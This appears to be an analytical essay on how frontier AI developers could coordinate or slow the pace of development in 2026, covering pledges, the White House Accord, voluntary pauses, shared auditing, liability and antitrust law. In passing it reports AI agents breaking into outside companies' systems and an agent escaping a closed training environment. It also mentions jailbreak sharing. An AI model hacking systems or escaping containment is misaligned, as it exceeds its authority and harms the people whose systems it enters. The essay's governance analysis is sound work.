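### The campaign for a slower pace

By June 2026 the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both discussing the speed of AI development, but they disagreed about who should control it and neither offered to slow down. OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and promised to explore how a credible pause could work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported both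 statements.

Their employees then went further than the companies had. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that 1,134 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies backed that month's appeal. Their signatures don't commit their employers to anything, but they showed that people who compete with one another could agree in public on what they wanted. The letter's title became the slogan of the autumn.

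Amodei took it up on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
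3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

He committed Anthropic only to the first step, letting outsiders watch it work, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. He did not promise that Anthropic would work more slowly, although he wrote the same day that the industry must slow down.

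Berkowitz quotes the replies, which came within hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details "need working through".

These posts are endorsements rather than commitments. One test of a commitment is whether an outsider could later show that the speaker had failed to keep it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis named no action, amount or date, so they could have carried on as before without contradicting their posts. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

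OpenAI later matched the commitment to embedded evaluators made by Anthropic, its closest rival, which is a point in favour of the race to the top. But both companies have kept the promise only in part. Zvi Mowshowitz, who praised them both for it, reports that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and he says letting outsiders in turned out to be expensive and annoying.

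David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded to the campaign by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour. The challenge was awkward because Sacks had spent the same day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up.

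### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. This group was wider than the one that answered Amodei's essay, since Berkowitz's account of that day does not include Meta or Nvidia.

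Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this. The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices.

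The text reads as more than an endorsement, since the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. But it contains very little to hold them to. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the deal, counted 308 words and found no named auditors, no deadlines and no consequences for companies that do not comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could therefore comply with a thorough audit and another with a brief one. The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake* reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

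One clause of the Accord is specific enough to test. It requires each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Four of the six signatories had disclosed within the previous ten weeks that their models had done this. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Google's disclosure, which followed an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, concerned break-ins at three companies in May. AI Central argues that every signatory already operated all four layers of control described in the Accord before it signed. If that is right, those controls were in place when the incidents happened and did not prevent them.

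None of the four layers limits the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In June the president had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had now apparently gone in the other direction.

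AI Central complains that the companies agreed to less than they had demanded in public. That is clearly true of Anthropic. Amodei had asked for limits on progress and for evaluators with constant access, but he signed a text with no limits, under which a single visit from an auditor could be enough. This is probably because so many people had to agree. A voluntary text can go no further than its least willing signatory will accept, and Trump had spent weeks attacking tougher controls. The Accord's breadth still has some value, because it covers xAI, which never signed the 2023 pledges, and commits all six companies to some outside scrutiny.

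The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". AI Central sees this as the main benefit for the largest companies, because they would have drafted the rules they must obey, while smaller rivals would have to build the same systems from scratch.

Any penalty for carelessness would have to come from outside the agreement. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to AI Central. The commission is investigating how the companies contain their agents and what they tell the public, and it plans to compel executives to testify.

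### The statements of 30 November

OpenAI made the next attempt to agree on pace. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share limits on AI progress. He suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own scores. Eight days later Altman and Brockman made the proposal company policy. OpenAI now wants limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. It also wants developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold.

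Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and called this a commitment every frontier developer should make. As it stands, nobody could catch a company breaking it, because the developer itself would decide whether it was giving up control, and an outsider might be able to prove otherwise only afterwards. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

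The publication of the perplexity scores is more solid, because OpenAI has already done it, at some commercial risk, and rivals can use the scores. Altman and Brockman said they wanted shared standards because they make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

Anthropic made its own announcement on the same day. In the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and described what Anthropic had already done on its own. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The National quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet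 With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that the company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, and barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later ones for its first 14 days.

The table below lists the promises companies have made. It omits OpenAI's two principles and Musk's and Hassabis's replies to Amodei, because these don't yet oblige anyone to do anything.

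| Promise | Who made it | What each must do | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, without xAI | Test models, guard weights, share and publish information on risks | Nobody | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including xAI and Z.ai | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay above the company's own limits | Mainly the company itself | No penalty |
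| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | Anthropic | Hold back dangerous models while it believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic | No penalty, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Give outside assessors access like an employee's | The evaluators | They can report it, but cannot punish it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Run four layers of controls and audits | Company staff, a board committee and an outside auditor | No penalty |
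| Delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | Anthropic | Start pretraining in January at the earliest; keep new models off AI research for 14 days | Anthropic, with embedded evaluators in a position to see | No penalty |

### What developers did on their own

Developers sometimes did more than they had promised. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal a pause. After its own models broke into outside systems, Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks.

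The pause was part of a larger effort at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is better than a fixed-length pause because the work ends when the problem is solved rather than on a fixed date. Axios adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

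In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. In its November statement, OpenAI called the September pause "a real competitive cost" but did not say how long the pause lasted or estimate the cost.

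Most of these decisions followed a problem inside the company that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work in the same summer, but each was fixing its own faults, and there is no sign of a bargain between them. Anthropic's November delay was an exception because no incident prompted it. The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's policy required, at least in the wording quoted, because the two companies were level by November. Anthropic therefore had no significant lead and was free to continue.

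Google does not seem to have slowed down, at least in public. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Releases are an imperfect guide to the pace of development, since a model that comes out in October may have finished its main training months before. Still, Hassabis's endorsement in September did not stop Google from launching four models in the autumn.

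Meta and xAI are harder to judge. Both signed the Accord, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but neither act required a change to a training schedule, and neither shows whether one took place.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models, and both brought out new flagships in November. Both companies paused some of their training between April and November, but the best score on Epoch AI's index still rose faster than usual over that period. The pauses did not visibly slow progress at the frontier, though the score might have risen even faster without them.

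The six-week November delay is nearly as long as a leading model typically stays in first place, and Amodei calls it "very substantial". But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even if Anthropic lost six whole weeks of progress, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old rate. It will probably lose less, because delaying a pretraining run does not stop work on existing models.

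It is also unclear whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares, listed on 19 November, rose by almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. This suggests that investors did not see it as a disaster, though one day's trading in a new share is weak evidence and they may have been reacting to other news.

The events of 2026 were much milder than the two-developer game, in which a careful developer usually loses to a rival that rushes. OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back, and in November they were still the two leaders. This suggests that a developer near the front can pause briefly without waiting for rivals to do the same, and still keep its position. The evidence does not extend to long pauses, since every pause so far has lasted weeks and the company that began it could end it at any time. Such pauses also give rivals little reason to follow, because they fall short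 of the credible commitment that slows competitors in the Chicago economists' model.

Anthropic, on its own, keeps a new frontier model away from AI research for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much it matters that rivals have not matched Anthropic's restraint. Some of it may be because the 14-day rule is a first attempt that Anthropic means to extend. But it is also what one would expect from a company that thinks the longer wait is necessary and does not want to be the only one waiting.

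## What can rivals bind one another to without a new law?

None of the promises developers made up to November 2026 carried a penalty, but rivals can create penalties without a new law. A chess club can expel a member for cheating, and a builder can sue a supplier for delivering late. Frontier developers could use similar private tools, ranging from exchanging warnings, which takes little effort, to signing contracts that make whoever breaks the rules forfeit money. The tools differ mainly in who would notice a breach and what the developer would lose.

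### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's director named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These are weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human control.

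If Anthropic finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it can share the prompt in confidence with the other five developers. They can then test it on their own models and fix the weakness before the prompt spreads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in this way.

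The arrangement works because it requires little of its members. Sharing a jailbreak reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model, and every member gains if the others share too. But a developer that warns its rivals about a new capability also reveals what has become possible. Nobody can force a member to speak, and a member that stays silent will rarely get caught.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing. It distinguished sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must usually tell an authority about an incident within a fixed time. When Google's models broke into other companies' systems that summer, the Forum's agreement left Google free to decide whether and when to tell the other members.

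### Common tests

A shared warning is more useful if everyone measures danger in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a scale for jailbreaks that the Forum has drafted. Assessors give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The points determine a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

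With a common scale for rating flaws, one company could not call a flaw minor when another would call it critical. But the scale doesn't require anyone to repair the flaw, and a developer that tests its own models can choose which results to show. A jailbreak also earns no points for capability if attackers could already do the same thing with existing tools. As those tools improve, a jailbreak's rating can fall even though it could still do the same damage.

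Outsiders could help enforce such a standard. A bank might refuse to buy a model with an unrepaired critical flaw, or an insurer might refuse to cover it. A developer that ignored the standard would then lose the customer or the insurance.

### Promises that wait for rivals

A conditional commitment takes effect only when enough others have made it. For example, some American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote in presidential elections, but only once states with at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined.

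Developers could write down a rule, such as a minimum testing period, and the number of signatures needed to bring it into force. Each developer would sign when ready and carry on as before until enough had signed. The rule would then bind all the signatories on the same day.

A conditional promise removes the danger of being careful alone. In the two-developer game, a careful developer gets 6 if its rival rushes, while two that rush get 15 each. A developer that signs a conditional promise still gets 15 if its rival refuses to sign. But once both have signed, each is still tempted to cheat, because it would get 54 by rushing and 45 by being careful.

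Conditional promises are enough only for developers that would be careful if they knew their rivals were. Hassabis and Amodei both said roughly this about themselves in January 2026. An offer to sign such a promise would test whether they meant it, at very little risk to either, since the promise wouldn't take effect until the others signed.

The hardest choice is how many signatures to require. If the five leading American developers must all sign, any one of them can block the rule. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If four signatures are enough, the fifth developer can keep racing while the others hold back. A compromise would start with an easy duty, such as a common incident report, and add more demanding ones as more developers joined.

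Anthropic's policy of February 2026 works the other way round, because it stops binding Anthropic when a competitor catches up.

### Pausing together after a failed test

The most detailed private scheme for slowing down comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), they propose a pause that begins when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The scheme has five steps:

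1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development work, and does so each time a model fails.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability, and the developers put suitable precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

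The third step separates this from the pauses of summer 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic each made alone. A developer has less to lose by testing honestly and reporting what it finds if its rivals stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure makes developers do it. In a stronger version, developers agree beforehand on when they will pause, so each can hold the others to the agreement. In a third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so companies can't arrange this version among themselves.

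A developer could escape the voluntary version by ignoring the criticism. It could escape the agreed version by testing leniently or by continuing in secret. A common auditor makes lenient testing harder, but it can only test the models it knows about.

Alaga and Schuett accept that tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, and that developers may decline to join the scheme or break a pause once it begins. The obstacle they stress most is antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to stop work.

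The scheme could also force developers to pause often. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing in any quarter. At least one would fail in 41% of quarters, so each developer would have to pause in about four quarters in ten, even though its own models fail in only one. In practice, failures would probably coincide more often because rival models resemble one another, and there would be fewer pauses. Limiting each pause to work related to the failure would also reduce the disruption.

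A scheme triggered only by failed evaluations could also miss an accident like the Hugging Face incident, in which the test's containment failed. Containment is separate from the model's score, so the scheme would need to count serious incidents as triggers as well.

### One auditor for everyone

A common auditor now looks more likely than it did in 2023. Hassabis proposed a standards body with US government backing in July 2026. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were planning to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to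 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier pledges, and accredit auditors. 李 relays these details from The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

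An auditor that served all the developers would make warnings easier to believe, because it would gain nothing by slowing one of them down. It could also tell rivals that a developer had paused a training run without revealing the model's capabilities, which would show how close the developer was to catching them.

For a shared auditor to work, the developers would have to agree on the tests, pay into a common fund, and give the auditor access during training as well as before release. The common fund matters because an auditor that depends on one client's fees has a reason to please that client. The auditor would tell all the signatories when a model failed, and the agreement would set the consequences. A developer could still hide a model, limit the auditor's access, or leave the agreement.

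Developers could easily leave SAFA, unlike members of the regulator it would copy, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses its business, whereas a developer expelled from SAFA could keep training and selling models. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises FINRA.

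Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers with no say in its standards. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum objected that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer public concern. That risk is real if SAFA has no sanctions, because most of its planned work would then overlap with what its members already say they do.

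### Punishing only those who promised

A group led by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has studied what sanctions could add to a voluntary promise. In the group's evolutionary models, developers copy others that are doing well rather than working out the best choice in advance, so successful behaviour spreads.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled developers that race in pairs for a large prize. Each can take precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. When the race is short and the prize is large, precautions are better for the developers as a group if p is above 1 − 1/s, but they become the prevailing choice without intervention only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

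If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Suppose the risk is 50%, which lies between them, and the prize is 100. If two developers both take precautions, each gets 50 on average. If only one skips them, it gets 0.5 × 1.5 × 100 = 75 on average and its rival gets nothing. The factor of 1.5 is included because a faster developer also gets the prize sooner. If both skip precautions, each gets 37.5 on average. Everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions, but those that skip them do better than careful rivals, so others copy them.

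Sanctions on all risk-takers would correct this, but they do harm when the risk is below 33%, because developers then gain more on average by moving fast. Han and colleagues therefore tried a narrower rule in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). Before the race, developers may agree to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, its rival or an institution sanctions it. Developers that never agreed face no sanction.

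In the short races studied, this produced good outcomes at every level of risk. Safe conduct spread where it was worthwhile, and developers remained free to move fast where the danger was low. The sanction has to outweigh the gain from cheating. At a risk of 50%, a developer that cheats alone gains 25, so the sanction would have to take away more than 25 on average.

These results depend on assumptions that fit frontier AI poorly. In the models, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, but a serious AI accident could also hurt rivals and the public, so a level of risk that suits the modeled developers might be far too high for everyone else. The models also describe a large population of developers that meet in pairs and imitate one another, while the real race has a handful of companies that plan ahead. Most importantly, someone in the models can detect a breach and impose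 the sanction. The results are a good argument for attaching a penalty to a voluntary promise, but developers still have to find someone to enforce it.

### Contracts with money at stake

Developers could create the penalty themselves. Each would sign a contract that sets out the precautions and names an auditor, and would pay a deposit to an independent holder, such as a bank. If the auditor found a breach, an arbitrator would hear both sides and could order the holder to pay the deposit to the other signatories or to a fund for safety research. A court could enforce the arbitrator's decision. This mechanism would be binding because the developer could not waive the loss.

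The deposit would have to be large. If the prize in the two-developer game is worth $100 billion, rushing gains a developer $9 billion. If the auditor catches 30% of breaches, the deposit must exceed $30 billion, which is more than a third of Anthropic's annual revenue at its November rate. Better detection would make the required deposit much smaller. If the auditor caught 90% of breaches, a little over $10 billion would be enough.

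A developer that broke the contract could try to hide the breach, pay the agreed sum and treat it as a cost of winning, or fight the contract in court. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum if they consider it a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. A rival could estimate its loss from a customer who left for a developer that skipped its tests, but its share of a small extra risk of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Courts also will not enforce an illegal contract, so the agreement would have to comply with competition law.

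No frontier developers are known to have signed such a contract. The sums involved are probably one reason. Another is that a company that expects to lead next year is reluctant to pay for the right to use its lead.

### When a promise becomes a claim to customers

A public promise can have some legal force even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. This applies even if the company had no duty to make the statement.

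If a developer falsely tells customers that an outside auditor has tested its model, the Commission can demand documents and testimony, and can bring a complaint if it finds a breach. Most companies settle and accept an order to stop the deception, keep records and submit to checks, often for 20 years. The investigation of AI companies that the Commission disclosed in September 2026 covers what they tell the public, so it could end in similar settlements.

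The Commission's remedies are weak. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that it could not use the quicker route it preferred to make companies give back the money they had gained. It can still seek money for customers by a slower and harder route. Large fines generally come only when a company breaks an earlier order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A developer could therefore finish a race before the Commission was able to fine it.

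Many safety promises would not get that far. A customer may rely on a claim that a model has passed a test, but few will choose a model because its maker kept it away from AI research for 14 days. OpenAI's statement that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control is too vague to prove false. A developer can also change its policy, as long as it announces the change before acting on it. The threat of liability gives companies a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words.

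Rivals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act. They can sue over false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act, if it has cost them sales or damaged their reputation. That could help police claims in product advertising, but a blog post about when to start a training run is unlikely to count as advertising. If a listed company such as Anthropic makes a false statement to investors, shareholders who lose money may also be able to sue.

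### What happened in the chemical industry

American chemical companies tried self-regulation without sanctions, and researchers have measured the results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

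The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution to cut. Each company set its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

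King and Lenox gathered data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Participants in Responsible Care, whose number rose from 130 to 160 during the 1990s, owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox used the government's register of toxic releases and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's pollution with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

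The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than their peers. After joining, they reduced their relative pollution more slowly than companies outside the programme. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress, but the data did not show that Responsible Care contributed to it.

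The evidence that membership made things worse is less secure. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully than nonmembers did. And if companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join, those problems could explain the members' slow progress.

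Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed that last problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not by itself clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana.

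They found that participation raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to nearly four years of cuts. The estimate depends on pressure in New Jersey having no direct effect in Louisiana, and that assumption would fail if Dow used the same new equipment in both places. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

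King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could fail because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike, so a careless one can join and use the programme's reputation to hide its carelessness. The White House Accord carries a similar risk, because a customer can't tell from a signature how thorough a company's audit was.

The industry responded to the criticism. By 2002 it had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and it later made outside certification compulsory for members. The poor results therefore apply to the original programme, in which companies assessed themselves.

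### Why the nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against every operator, and all of them joined.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other operators, to each plant about every two years. They watch people at work and rate the plant against INPO's standards. The ratings are not public, but INPO has shown them to the operators' chief executives at their annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other operators it puts at risk. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute if the costs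 of an accident anywhere in the country exceed the plant's own insurance.

INPO's peer pressure is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, calls the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO needed that backing at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner it had pressed for years to improve, with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better after that. INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

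Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But the comparison with Responsible Care is useful because each industry acted after a disaster that threatened all its members, and only the nuclear industry had outside inspection backed by real penalties.

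| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies, and all take part | Yes | No, up to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | Few companies, but xAI and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum |
| One company's accident harms the rest | Yes | Yes, mainly through reputation | Yes |
| Little competition for customers | Yes, most operators had a local monopoly | No | No |
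| Expert inspection from outside the company | Yes | No | Partly, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Bad inspections cost money | Yes, through insurance | No | No |
| A regulator can shut down a dangerous operation | Yes, through its licence | Not for breaking the codes | No American agency licenses frontier models |

Frontier developers are few, and they already share a reputation, as the investigation of several AI companies at once showed. Outside experts can also inspect them, although the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI still lack full access. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, adds that successful programmes need a place where members can revise the rules. The Frontier Model Forum already provides one, and SAFA could provide another.

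The largest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers is competition. A nuclear operator lost no customers to a neighbouring utility when it shut a reactor for repairs, so it could share its methods freely, but a frontier developer that stops for two months may lose its lead. INPO's inspectors also judged a mature technology against practices that engineers largely understood, while nobody yet knows which precautions are enough for a model that can help build its successor.

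Without a new law, developers could set up a mutual insurer whose premiums depended on an auditor's findings, so that a careless developer would pay more even before anything went wrong. But they could not give the insurer or auditor the power to stop an unwilling rival's training run, and a developer that disliked its premium could leave. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far members of an industry may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, so even modest penalties might create legal problems.

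## Does competition law let rivals agree on the pace of development?

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, lets rival developers cooperate on many kinds of safety work, but it probably does not let them agree to slow down. Its purpose is to keep rivals competing. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, for example, would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so prices stay low. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law is meant to keep them in it because drivers benefit. A pact that frees AI developers from their own dilemma has the same form as an agreement between the stations to keep prices high, even if the public would gain from it.

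### The Sherman Act and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises all of Tuesday's bread to one café can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints, and courts use two tests to identify them.

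Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal in themselves, or "per se". Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court does not ask whether it did any harm or whether the companies meant well. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

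Both tests require an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic ran no risk under Section 1 when each paused some training in the summer of 2026, because each decided alone. But an agreement need not be written or signed, and the conditional commitments described earlier, which bind everyone once enough developers have signed, would plainly count. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to a case under the Federal Trade Commission Act. In 2006 the Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

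A breach of Section 1 can be a crime, although prosecutors mostly save criminal charges for secret cartels. Developers that announced a safety pact would have more to fear from their customers, who can sue for three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum.

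### Why slowing down can count as restricting output

The law firm Holland & Knight, in its analysis of Amodei's proposal, warns that a court could treat limits on the quantity, quality or pace of production as restrictions of output. If every baker in a town agrees to bake a fifth fewer loaves, the price of bread rises. An agreement to slow AI development doesn't reduce the number of subscriptions on sale, but it can lower their quality. If four developers all delay their next models by three months, a customer who pays $20 a month spends $60 in that time on an older model.

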